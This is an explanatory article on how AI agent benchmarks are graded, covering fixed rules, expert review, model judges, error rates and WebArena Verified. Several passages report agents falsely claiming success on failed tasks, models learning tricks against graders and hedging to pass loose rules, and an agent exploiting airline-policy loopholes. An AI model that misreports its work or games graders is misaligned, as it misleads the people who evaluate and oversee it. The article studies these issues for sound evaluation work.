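# Deterministic grading and expert judgement in AI agent benchmarks

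## What a grader decides and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database. An agent benchmark consists of a set of tasks, the environment in which the agent works, and a grader, which is a program, a person or another model that judges each attempt. The published score is usually the share of attempts that the grader passed. Grading errors therefore directly affect the score, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether a low score is due to a weak agent or an overly strict grader.

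*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most widely used of these benchmarks. It has 812 tasks to carry out on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a software-development site and a shop's administration pages. The best agent in the original study, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample. By May 2026, the top score on Steel.dev's public *WebArena* leaderboard was 74.3%.

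### Why an agent is harder to mark than an exam

A grader can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing each answer with the letter in the key. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent's result may instead be free text, code or a set of edited files, and that each of these needs a specially designed check.

The result of a task is often in the agent's environment rather than in its answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, gives the example of a booking agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked". The grader has to check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide therefore separates the outcome, meaning the final state of the environment, from the trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw, said and did. A careful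 grader may also have to check things the task never mentioned, because an agent can book the right flight but also cancel someone else's.

An agent can also usually complete a task in more than one way. Some older benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a stored sequence, which penalised agents that took a different path. Zhou and colleagues checked the result instead. But even a check on results can assume a particular path. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that can create the forum post a task asks for without sending the browser request that the validator uses to detect success.

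### Programs, experts and model judges

A deterministic grader is a program that applies fixed rules, so it always gives the same verdict on the same output. It may compare the agent's answer with a reference answer (the stored answer or end state), search for keywords, run software tests or query a database. Some benchmarks make this easier by requiring structured output, which is an answer in a prescribed machine-readable form, such as JSON with named fields of set types. According to Anthropic, such graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they are brittle and can reject valid answers that their designers did not expect.

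Expert judgement means that someone qualified in the task's field examines the work itself. An expert can recognise a good solution that the task's writers did not foresee. Expert review takes time and money, and experts without an agreed standard may apply different ones. Benchmark designers often give them a rubric, a written list of criteria to judge one by one.

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade an attempt, usually as a cheaper substitute for an expert. It can grade freely worded answers and scales to thousands of attempts, but its verdict can change from one run to the next, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human graders. Many benchmarks combine different kinds of grader. The original WebArena used fixed rules for most purposes and GPT-4 to judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference when the wording could vary widely.

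### Four attempts at one task

In one WebArena task, the agent uses a shop's administration pages to answer the question "What are the top three best selling products in Jan. 2023?" *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of a 165-task subset, lists the steps: open the Bestsellers report, set the period to a month, enter 1 to 31 January 2023, run the report and check that it has three rows.

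Suppose the three rows are Alder Backpack, Cork Yoga Mat and Steel Flask, and the grader is a keyword rule that passes any answer containing all three names exactly as stored. The names and the four attempts in the table are invented.

| Attempt | What the agent did | Final answer | Is the answer right? | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected form | Ran the January report | "Alder Backpack, Cork Yoga Mat, Steel Flask" | Yes | Pass |
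| Reworded | Ran the January report | "Backpack (Alder), yoga mat (cork) and flask (steel)" | Yes | Fail |
| Long list | Ran the report for the whole year | Ten product names, the right three among them | No | Pass |
| Guess | Opened no report; picked three products from the shop's front page | "Alder Backpack, Cork Yoga Mat, Steel Flask" | Yes, by luck | Pass |

The reworded answer is a false rejection, because the grader fails a correct attempt. Passing the long list is a false acceptance, since the shop manager asked for three products and still does not know which three they are. A stricter rule that accepted only the stored text would fail the long list, but it would still fail the reworded answer too.

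The guess is harder to grade because its final answer matches the first attempt's character for character, so no grader that reads only the answer can separate them. Gan and colleagues use the label "unsupported guess" for an answer with no basis in the pages the agent observed. Such a guess lacks evidence grounding, which means that what an agent claims is supported by what it saw during the attempt. Detecting this takes a verifier, a grader that inspects the trajectory or the files produced and gives reasons for its verdict. Whether the guess should fail depends on what the benchmark is for. It gives the shop manager the right three names, but it doesn't show a researcher whether the agent can find sales figures. In the counts that follow, an attempt is correct if its result is right, even if it was a lucky guess.

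### Counting the errors

Take 200 attempts, of which 40 are in fact correct, and a grader with the following (made-up) record.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 28 | 12 (false rejections) | 40 |
| Faulty attempts | 8 (false acceptances) | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct attempts that the grader passes, here 28 of 40, or 70%. Specificity is the share of faulty attempts that it fails, here 152 of 160, or 95%. Precision is the share of passed attempts that are correct, here 28 of 36, or 78%.

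This grader reports a score of 36 out of 200, or 18%, which is close to the true 20% only by luck. It got 20 verdicts wrong, but the wrong passes and wrong fails mostly cancelled out in the total. They don't cancel out for anyone who uses the individual verdicts. If a developer trains the next model on the 36 passed attempts, 8 of those examples are actually failures and teach it to do the job badly. For this reason, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a test of graders for web agents, uses precision as its main measure.

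Accuracy, the measure most people would use, is the share of all verdicts that are right. It can be high even for a useless grader if most attempts fail. Here it is 180 of 200, or 90%, but a program that marked every attempt as a failure without reading it would score 80%. On WebArena in 2023, the best agent passed about 14% of tasks, so such a program would have agreed with the official verdicts on that agent about 86% of the time.

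Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a similar case with 1,000 items, 200 of which had the property a judge had to detect. The judge detected 40 of them and raised no false alarms, so its accuracy was 84% even though it missed the other 160. Accuracy can also rank two judges in the wrong order. In another of their cases, where only 8.3% of items were positive, a judge with 57% sensitivity and 92% specificity had 90% accuracy, while a judge with 76% sensitivity and 85% specificity had 85% accuracy.

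Their remedy is balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which reverses that order (81% for the more sensitive judge, 75% for the other) and gives the fail-everything program only 50%. The argument for it rests on a bit of algebra. If a fraction *x* of an agent's attempts are correct, the expected pass rate is

pass rate = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

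So the measured gap between two agents is their true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the grader in the table the multiplier is 0.65, and a real difference of 10 points shows up as 6.5. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the most of the real difference. This is a good reason to choose judges by balanced accuracy for leaderboards. It is a weaker reason when selecting training examples, because balanced accuracy weighs both kinds of error equally and a false acceptance may do much more damage there than a false rejection.

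The same formula has a less obvious consequence. Keep the grader exactly as it is, at 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and change only how good the agent is:

| Attempts truly correct | Score the grader reports | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5% | 61% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 78% | 90% |
| 80% | 57% | 98% | 75% |

With a weak agent the reported score is slightly too high, because there are so many faulty attempts to let through by mistake. With a strong agent it is far too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point where the bias changes sign. It falls at a true success rate of 75% for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and at about 14% for the grader in the table. A grader that looked harmless when agents solved a seventh of the tasks can thus hide a large part of their progress later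 on. (This assumes that the two error rates stay put as agents improve, and they may not. A stronger agent might well find more of the unusual routes that a fixed rule misses.)

Estimating the rates of false acceptance and false rejection requires checking passed runs as well as failed ones. Gan and colleagues reread only the runs that the automatic evaluator had failed, so their review could find false rejections but not false acceptances, and their corrections could only raise the score.

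### A valid verdict and a repeatable one

Zhu and colleagues turned their analysis of 17 benchmarks into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of criteria that a benchmark should meet. Its central idea for grading is outcome validity, which means that a positive evaluation result should indicate that the agent succeeded at the task. They state this as an equivalence, so a grader must pass an attempt if and only if it succeeded. Full outcome validity therefore requires a sensitivity and a specificity of 100%.

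They pair outcome validity with task validity, which holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The lucky guess shows why both are necessary. The grader correctly accepted a right answer, so outcome validity holds (on the convention adopted above), but an agent that couldn't read a sales report passed, so task validity fails.

A grader is reproducible if it gives the same verdict each time it grades the same attempt. This doesn't make it accurate, since a program that passes every attempt is perfectly reproducible but useless. The keyword rule rejects "yoga mat (cork)" on every run, so repeating the grading does nothing to reduce that error. When a model judge's verdicts vary, repeated grading reveals the variation, and a majority vote may remove some of it. Regrading doesn't address variation in the agent itself, which may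 solve a task on one run and fail it on the next even when the grader is flawless.

Designers sometimes have to trade one property for the other. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* says the software company dropped model judges from its revised version of WebArena because exact comparison gives consistent verdicts without sampling variance. The developers rewrote tasks that were too open-ended for exact comparison. For example, an agent that had to give the main criticisms of a product now has to list the titles of all its reviews with two stars or fewer. The new verdict is easy to reproduce and probably more often right, but the task now measures whether an agent can filter a list instead of whether it can read reviews and pick out what matters.

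### The yardstick can be wrong too

Calculating any of these quantities requires knowing which attempts are correct. In practice, "correct" nearly always means "judged correct by experts". Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human evaluation as the truth and assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure.

Data from Lù and colleagues give some idea of how much error this assumption hides. Six experts on web agents labelled 1,302 trajectories, and for one agent's WebArena runs a second expert labelled the same attempts. The two labels on success agreed 89.3% of the time. Because each verdict is either success or failure, one label must be wrong in the other 10.7% of cases, so the average error rate of a single label is at least 5%. The annotators settled ambiguous cases by discussion, which presumably improved the final labels, but 5% is as large as the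 false-acceptance rate of the grader in the table above (8 of 160). At that level, a disagreement between grader and expert does not show which of them was wrong. Raw agreement also has the same weakness as accuracy, because two people who mark most attempts as failures will often agree by chance. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

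A fixed rule is still open to human error, because people wrote the reference answer. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues had two annotators answer each information-seeking question, and a third settled disagreements. An audit of all 812 tasks for *WebArena Verified*, the 2025 revision that ServiceNow maintains, still found evaluations to repair and instructions to clarify. ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* (2026) lists reference answers among the items its reviewers corrected.

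Anthropic advises keeping only tasks on which two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. This removes much of the noise but may also remove the tasks where judgement matters most. It also cannot cover every solution an agent might find. In one flight-booking test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had thought possible, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

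## How exact-match, keyword and structured-output graders work

A deterministic grader extracts the answer from the agent's output, then compares it with the reference. Either step can go wrong. The comparison can range from a loose keyword search to a check of every field in a database, and the best-seller task shows which wrong answers each kind accepts.

### Matching text

The loosest common rule searches the answer for keywords. WebArena's version, must_include, records a success if the reference appears anywhere in the output, as Miyai, Zhao and colleagues explain in *WebChoreArena* (2025), a harder set of tasks on the same websites.

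```
names = ["Alder Backpack", "Cork Yoga Mat", "Steel Flask"]
PASS if every name in names occurs somewhere in the answer
```

The rule ignores everything around the names, so it accepts a chatty but correct answer and also the list of ten products. Numbers are especially prone to false matches, because "10" occurs inside "100". *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark that tests web agents on old and new designs of the same sites, avoids this by matching only at word boundaries. It also has a must_exclude rule, which fails any answer containing a forbidden phrase. That rule would catch the long list only if the person who wrote it had named the wrong products in advance.

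Exact match compares the whole answer with the whole reference, usually after a clean-up step called normalisation.

```
PASS if normalise(answer) == normalise("Alder Backpack, Cork Yoga Mat, Steel Flask")
```

Without normalisation, the comparison is too strict. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, describe a data-science benchmark whose default scorer treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers. Ishmam and Marino's normaliser converts accented letters and curly quotation marks to plain ones, ignores capitalisation, collapses spaces and strips formatting marks and punctuation from the edges. It can also read numbers written as "57.7 million", "13th" and "thirteen". *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, so that 1/2 can match 0.5.

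Any of these clean-up steps can have bugs. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026), a study of whether long professional instructions help AI models, graded climate-science answers with a normaliser that removed several punctuation marks but not commas. Some stored answers ended in a comma, so the grader rejected "evaporation" when the stored answer was "evaporation,". Fixing this gave credit to 32 more responses across seven questions.

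Even with a flawless normaliser, exact match rejects "The top three were Alder Backpack, Cork Yoga Mat and Steel Flask" for its extra words. Miyai and colleagues address this by adding an instruction to the task, such as "Provide only the answer without any additional words."

### Comparing typed fields

A stricter approach is to require structured output from the agent, normalise each field according to its type, such as a date, a number or a list of names, and compare it with the expected value.

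```
response = read_json(output)              # unreadable JSON fails
PASS if response.task_type == "retrieve"
    and response.status == "success"
    and same_items(response.retrieved_data, names)
```

The table shows the results under the three rules for the four earlier attempts and a fifth that gives the right names in a full sentence. The results for the typed rule are for the case where each agent enters the same products, in the same words, in the data field.

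| Attempt | Keyword | Exact match | Typed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected form | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Right names in a full sentence | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Reworded names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Long list | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Lucky guess | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Typed comparison does best here, although the lucky guess passes all three rules. It rejects the long list because the list has ten items instead of three, and the surrounding sentence doesn't affect the result because the names have their own field. It still rejects "Backpack (Alder)", but an agent filling in a field for product names will probably copy the shop's wording.

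### WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified* is the most thorough conversion of an existing benchmark to typed comparison. As part of an audit of all 812 tasks, it replaced both substring matching and the GPT-4 judge with typed exact matching.

An agent now returns a JSON object with four fields. One gives the type of work: retrieving data, changing something or navigating to a page. Another gives the status, which is either success or a specific error such as "not found" or "permission denied". The original benchmark had a catch-all "N/A" for impossible tasks. The other two fields hold the retrieved data and an explanation of any error.

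The *WebArena Verified* quick-start guide works through an example in which an agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The grader converts the months in both the agent's answer and the reference to full names in lower case, so the two match. It converts currency, web addresses and map coordinates in a similar way. The result file shows each value before and after conversion, so a user can spot a faulty conversion. It also includes checksums that let two laboratories confirm they ran the same grader on the same data.

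The work-type field prevents one kind of false acceptance. On some tasks that asked for data, the original WebArena checked only whether the agent had reached the right page, so an agent could pass without reporting anything. The new grader fails an agent that does this. The field can presumably also cause a false rejection if an agent finds the right data but labels its work as navigation.

For tasks that change something, the original grader compared text from chosen elements of the final web page with the expected text, so a redesign of the page could break the check. The revised benchmark verifies the backend, meaning the site's stored data, indirectly. Its grader reads a log of the traffic between the browser and the server and looks for the request that should have made the change, along with the server's response. Because the log is a file, anyone can regrade an old run without starting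 the websites. However, an agent may make the change through a request the grader does not expect, as with the forum post described earlier.

According to *Evaluation*, a page in ServiceNow's project documentation, every task has exactly one check on the structured answer, but the number of traffic checks varies and a retrieval task may have none. A lucky guess would pass a retrieval task that has no traffic check.

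The revision reduced false rejections by about 11% on the one baseline agent that the developers evaluated. If that is a relative reduction, 100 false rejections would become about 89, a modest gain for an audit of 812 tasks. The figure doesn't include the false acceptances that the new checks prevent. An agent that words its answers differently could also gain more or less.

The developers also changed how they report scores. WebArena generates many tasks from shared templates, such as the same question about different months, so the revised benchmark averages over templates to keep those with many variants from dominating the score. It also reports 95% confidence intervals. To reduce evaluation cost, the developers released a subset of hard tasks. The original subset had 137 tasks and cut the cost by 83%, and a later release had 258 tasks.

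The drawback is that each task must now state its answer format. In one order-counting task, the agent must return a list of objects, each with a "month" field and a "count" field. ServiceNow puts these instructions in the task's wording, so a score on the new wording partly measures whether the agent follows a format. This probably distorts scores only slightly for current models, which rarely have trouble producing valid JSON. Stating the format also settles what the question meant. For a count of orders this is mostly an improvement, because an agent should not fail for guessing wrongly how its user wanted the months laid out. Requiring a format does much more harm when none fits the original question, as when the request for a product's main criticisms became a request for review titles.

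### Numbers with a tolerance

Two correct analyses can give slightly different numbers, so graders for scientific work usually accept a range.

```
PASS if, for every value, |submitted - reference| <= tolerance
```

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses 111 tasks to test whether agents can reproduce results from 20 astrophysics papers. The agent puts its numbers into a prescribed structure. The papers' own authors set the tolerances, to allow for random sampling and for numerical effects that differ between equally correct implementations. One task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). Another is to find three peaks in the distribution of black-hole masses and the two ends of each peak's uncertainty interval, nine numbers in all.

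An agent gets credit only if all the values in a task are right. This makes long answers much harder. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each of nine numbers right, and the errors were independent, it would pass only 63% of the time. (Real errors are rarely independent, since one wrong step early in an analysis tends to spoil everything after it.)

Many graders use a single percentage for every question instead. Kassis accepts numbers within 1% of the reference, and Zheng and Hsu's strict grader accepts 2%. This is convenient but doesn't suit every quantity. For the star count, 1% is about 8,600 stars, so an agent could omit one of the four conditions and still pass if that condition excluded few stars. For the position of a peak estimated from random samples, 1% might be too tight. A percentage range also shrinks to nothing as the reference approaches zero, so Kassis adds a very small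 absolute allowance. Choosing a sensible tolerance requires knowing where the number comes from, so grading still relies on expert judgement, but only once, when the author writes the task.

### Checking the final state

When the task is to change something, the grader can ignore the agent's message and inspect the result. Suppose the shop manager asks the agent to mark January's three best sellers as featured products.

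```
featured = names of all products the shop now marks as featured
PASS if featured == {"Alder Backpack", "Cork Yoga Mat", "Steel Flask"}
    and all other shop data is unchanged
```

When a grader checks only the end state, the agent's wording and the steps it took don't affect the score. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) grades this way across 47 simulated business applications. In one task, a video meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to look up which one takes priority, add "[RESCHEDULED]" to the title of the other and post a summary with both ID numbers to a chat channel. The grader checks only what the applications contain at the end and gives no partial credit. Shepard and Salimans list τ³-bench as another benchmark that grades the end state. It is the latest version of τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while serving a user.

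An agent's final message is poor evidence that it completed the task. In AutomationBench, the agent wrongly declared success in 72% of its failures with Anthropic's Opus, 84% with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and 91% with Google's Gemini.

The equals sign in the pseudocode matters because, if the rule only required the three products to be among those featured, an agent could pass by featuring the whole catalogue. Shepard and Salimans guard against this with negative assertions, which check that something did not happen. For example, an agent fails if it emails everyone in the company to be sure of reaching the right person.

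Some requests specify what must stay the same. *AgentProofBench* (2026) includes a project tracker task in which the agent must give the item "Plot B3 - Herbs" a new assignee and keep its existing status. The grader needs the original status, "Dormant", to check that it hasn't changed. Labels that account for such explicit requests differ from the standard labels in 19 cases across seven tasks.

State checks can agree well with human judgement. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hard-coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge working from the agent's record and screenshots matched it on 95. But state checks can still rely on string matching. AutomationBench, for example, compares text in the final state exactly, so an agent fails if it paraphrases a value it was supposed to copy.

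### Running unit tests

For programming tasks, the grader runs the agent's code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For example, if the task is to write a function that finds the best sellers in any set of orders, the grader runs the function on chosen sets of orders and checks whether it returns the expected best sellers for each.

```
PASS if top_sellers(january_orders, 3) == ["Alder Backpack", "Cork Yoga Mat", "Steel Flask"]
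    and top_sellers(no_orders, 3) == []
```

A program usually counts as correct only if it passes every test supplied with the problem. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* follows this convention for a set of short programming problems. Unit tests accept any program that behaves correctly, however it is written, but they check its behaviour only on the inputs they include. A function that returned the same three names for any non-empty list of orders would pass both tests above, even though it would return the wrong names for most other lists.

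### Finding the answer in the output

All these comparisons assume that the grader has found the right piece of output. This is easy when the output is a JSON field or a database. When an agent writes freely, the answer may be somewhere in pages of code, tables and commentary, and the grader needs a parser to find it.

Zheng and Hsu measured how much this step matters. They tested LAMBDA on 153 data-analysis questions, each with a single number as its answer. LAMBDA is an assistant that writes and runs code, comments on the results and suggests next steps. A human reviewer read every transcript and found that 72 answers matched the reference.

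Zheng and Hsu's simplest parser took the last number in the output. In LAMBDA's output, this was often a confidence level or the number of an item in its list of suggestions. With this parser, the strict grader passed 19 of the 72 correct attempts, a sensitivity of 26% (Zheng and Hsu call this "recall").

The improved parser splits the output into blocks and scores each by how many words it shares with the question, with a bonus for phrases such as "the answer is". It takes the numbers from the best block and discards line numbers and array positions. If one to three numbers remain, it sends them to the grader. With the same grading rule, sensitivity rose to 86% (62 of 72 correct answers passed). Neither version passed any of the 81 wrong answers.

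Both figures also depend on what Zheng and Hsu call a nudge. If the parser finds no number, or more than three, the system asks the agent up to twice for a single number with no explanation. Without nudges, the improved parser reached only 24%. Neither the improved parser nor the nudges alone came close to 86%.

However, the 24% overstates the grader's own failings, because the human labels describe the full transcripts, including the replies to nudges. Nudging produced a gradable answer on 94 tasks, and in 78 of those even a language model could not find an answer in the earlier output, so in many cases the agent hadn't yet committed to a number. Benchmark designers have to decide whether an agent deserves credit for giving one when asked again, and their choice has a large effect on the pass rate. With a lenient model grader as a fallback, LAMBDA passed 16% of tasks without nudges and 46%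 with them.

One case shows how arbitrary an extraction error can be. The question asked for the probability that a borrower had a mortgage or owned a home. The agent calculated and printed the correct answer, 0.61, but then also printed the first rows of the data, which contained dozens of other numbers. The parser selected a block of code and extracted the 2 from an instruction to round to two decimal places. In another run, the agent did the same calculation, the parser selected a different block, and the answer passed.

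The strict grader can be slightly lenient. If the parser supplies three numbers, the grader compares the reference answer with the closest one, so the agent in effect gets three tries. This caused no problems on these 153 tasks, but it could on questions whose answers are small whole numbers. One reviewer assigned the labels and could see the automatic grades during a first pass, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off, but a 60-point gap is too large for this to explain.

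A benchmark can avoid most of the parsing by specifying where the answer goes. Kassis tells the model to end with a line that begins "Answer:" and marks a response wrong if the parser cannot read it, even if the answer is correct. This is fair if the instruction is clear and the agent can be expected to follow it.

### How authors test their rules

The author of a grading rule can test it like other software, by running it on answers whose verdict is already known. Kassis did this with rules written for 60 selected problems from BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's collection of bioinformatics problems. Kassis wrote the rules from the benchmark's rubrics, and they did not use a model judge.

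Kassis built 313 test cases that varied capitals, formatting and values at the edge of the permitted range. They exposed two bugs. In one problem, the normaliser wrote sample names with an underscore while the rule looked for names without one, so correct answers failed. In another, the rule for the answer "LINE" also accepted "LINE-2", a different answer.

Kassis also tested the rules on a separate set of 32 answers invented to fool them, for example by denying the right answer ("not X"), hedging ("X or Y") or adding extra items. The standard rules rejected only 16. Rules that look for any accepted name of the right answer, which Kassis used for 22 of the 60 problems, rejected one of six. Kassis then tried stricter versions that reject negations, alternatives and answers longer than 15 words. Together these rejected 31 of the 32 and still accepted 16 of 17 correct answers.

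When Kassis applied the stricter rules to the real responses, no score changed, so the model being tested (Gemini 3.8 Flash) had not exploited the loopholes in the original rules. That is reassuring about those scores but much less so about the original rules, because a different model may hedge more, and training a model with those rules as its reward would encourage hedging. Shepard and Salimans tested for this problem by training models against AutomationBench's grader, then strengthening the grader against the tricks the models learned.

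Ishmam and Marino made testing part of writing each rule. For each of TimeWarp's 231 goals, a language-model agent drafted a rule along with three correct answers in different wordings and three wrong answers that were close to correct. A second agent then looked for answers that the rule would wrongly accept or reject, and Ishmam and Marino reviewed the cases it flagged. Every finished rule had to accept the reference answer and the three correct examples, and reject the three near misses and the reference answers to other tasks. The process also uncovered five wrong reference answers. If a rule crashes, the software reports an error instead of recording a failure for the agent being graded.

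The resulting rules agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on all but one (99.87%) of the runs that Ishmam and Marino collected as training examples. This is weak evidence that the rules catch wrong answers, because the judge had passed 98.57% of those runs and a rule that passed everything would have agreed almost as often. At most 11 failed runs were available to test this. The agent that produced the runs had also received the desired outcome in advance, so it probably worded its answers much like the reference. The agreement does suggest that the rules seldom reject a correct answer in a familiar form. The near misses and the second agent's attacks are better evidence that the rules reject wrong answers.

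Neither test measures how a grader handles an answer that nobody anticipated. Someone has to read real attempts to find that out, as Gan and colleagues did when they found correct state changes that a final string rule had missed. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared its own largely rule-based grader with experts and found 95.5% agreement. All 19 disagreements were false rejections.

### Which tasks fit a fixed rule

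A task can be made checkable without changing what it tests if the environment determines one result, or a small set of results that the task writer can list. Looking up a record, counting orders, changing a setting and writing a function with specified behaviour all qualify. An analysis for which several sound methods could give different answers qualifies only if the task names the method. In one of Zheng and Hsu's cases, the agent reported a one-sided p-value of 0.006, but the reference answer was the two-sided value, 0.012. No reasonable tolerance would accept both values, but specifying a two-sided test in the question would have prevented the mismatch.

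*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* cites an analysis that classed 81% of WebArena tasks as ones a fixed program could complete without a language model. If a program can compute the result from the site's data, a program can also check it. The other 19% require a model to interpret free text, as in summarising reviews. Some of those may still have a single right answer, so 81% is a rough estimate of the share that a program can grade, and is more likely to be too low than too high.

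TimeWarp's rules cover 229 of its 231 goals, but the goals were written with short, definite answers. Benchmarks often select tasks this way. Ye and colleagues included only quantitative tasks, and Kassis left out three problems whose answers were large tables. High coverage in such benchmarks therefore doesn't show how much of a profession's work a fixed rule could grade.

Tasks that call for judgement are harder to grade deterministically. AutomationBench includes some of them, provided the agent records its decision in the system, for instance by scoring a sales lead or sending a request to a particular queue. The grader then checks the decision, which is often what a business cares about, but not the reasons for it. This works when a written policy makes one choice correct. When competent people would disagree, the agent is graded on whether it matches the preference of whoever wrote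 the rule. If there are only four queues, an agent that picks one at random will also be right a quarter of the time.

Asking a language model which criteria a verifier can check is risky. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested this on 73 criteria from an AI agent used in credit decisions, and every model leaned towards claiming that a verifier could check criteria that in fact needed judgement. Only 24 of the criteria needed judgement, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study recommends running the checks to find out which criteria a verifier can handle. Ishmam and Marino did roughly this, and used a model judge for the two remaining goals, which called for a subjective comparison.

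## Correct work that fixed rules reject

Even a carefully tested fixed rule can reject correct work that its writer didn't anticipate. On five web benchmarks, the official rules passed only 56% of the attempts that experts judged successful. Some causes of these false rejections are easy to remove, but others tend to return when a stronger agent attempts the tasks.

### How a correct attempt fails

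The simplest cause is wording. In one WebArena task, agents must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. One agent replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. Lù and colleagues report that the official rule failed this answer because it required an exact match to "Acadia National Park". Data types can cause the same problem. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code behind published scientific papers and answer questions about the results. For one task, the stored answer was the text "True", so the grader found no match when an agent returned the logical value true.

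A question may also have several right answers when the answer key lists only one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such questions from CORE-Bench. One asks for the colour of the line with the highest value, but two plots show the same quantity in different colours. Another asks for a p-value when the results contain three.

Rejecting correct work is harder to avoid in open-ended science. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) set agents 24 problems that involve drawing a conclusion from raw data on gene activity in tissue. The agent must state its conclusion in a fixed vocabulary, and a program compares that conclusion with the answer key. Diks and colleagues dropped many candidate conclusions that did not reproduce and had scientists review the rest, but they concede that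 their grader still penalises some valid claims they did not anticipate.

Other rules reject valid methods. SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark that gives an agent a bug report and the project's code, then runs hidden tests taken from the original human fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a tool for checking Python programs. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the human programmer created but the bug report doesn't mention. If an agent fixes the bug without creating a function of that name, the test file crashes on import before any test of the fix runs.

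Sometimes the grader enforces a requirement that the task never stated. Another SWE-bench Verified task describes only one of the three faults that the human programmer fixed in a mathematical function, but the tests cover all three. Anthropic gives a simpler case from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in which the agent must write a script and the tests expect it at a path the instructions don't mention. The evaluation group METR had tasks whose instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it, so agents that ignored the stated target did better than those that followed it.

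The last cause is a tolerance that is too tight. The makers of CORE-Bench ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer in the range

mean ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the three results. This is the standard 95% prediction interval, and for noisy results it is generous, at almost five standard deviations either side. But if all three runs give the same number, *s* is zero and the range shrinks to a single point. A difference in the last decimal place is then enough to fail a correct answer. Rounding caused similar trouble. Anthropic mentions an answer of "96.12" that failed because the grader expected "96.124991…". Nadgir and colleagues describe the reverse, an agent that reported the full value from a text file when the key held the rounded value from a figure.

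### A better solution marked as a failure

The airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found is harder to classify. It arose in τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The airline's policy forbade changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader treated refusal as the correct response to such requests. In its system card for the model, Anthropic describes two ways around the ban. The agent could cancel the booking and make a new one, which didn't count as a modification under the policy. Or it could upgrade the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then change the flight, since the ban no longer applied.

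Anthropic's engineering guide calls the result a better solution for the user, while the system card more cautiously says the behaviour conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. Whether the grader was right depends on whose goal counts. The rejection was false by the letter of the policy, but an airline that had written the rule to stop customers changing cheap tickets would probably agree with the grader. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes.

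Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which fixed these loopholes and other grading and set-up faults. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 70% to 77.4%, and the older Claude Opus 4.1's from 63% to 77.9%. The two newer models were therefore about level on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. These results call for some caution because Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models, but it sent the fixes to the benchmark's creators and advised against using the airline section to compare models.

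### How often the rules reject correct work

Lù and colleagues provide the broadest measurement, using 1,302 expert-labelled trajectories from four models working on tasks from five web benchmarks. Against those labels, the benchmarks' official rules had 83.8% precision and 55.9% recall (sensitivity), while a model judge based on GPT-4o had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall.

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of attempts a grader passes for each attempt that really succeeded. This is 0.67 for the rules and 1.19 for the judge, so the rules understated success by a third and the judge overstated it by about a fifth. Neither error was the same for every agent, as the success rates on WebArena show:

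| Agent | Experts | Official rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

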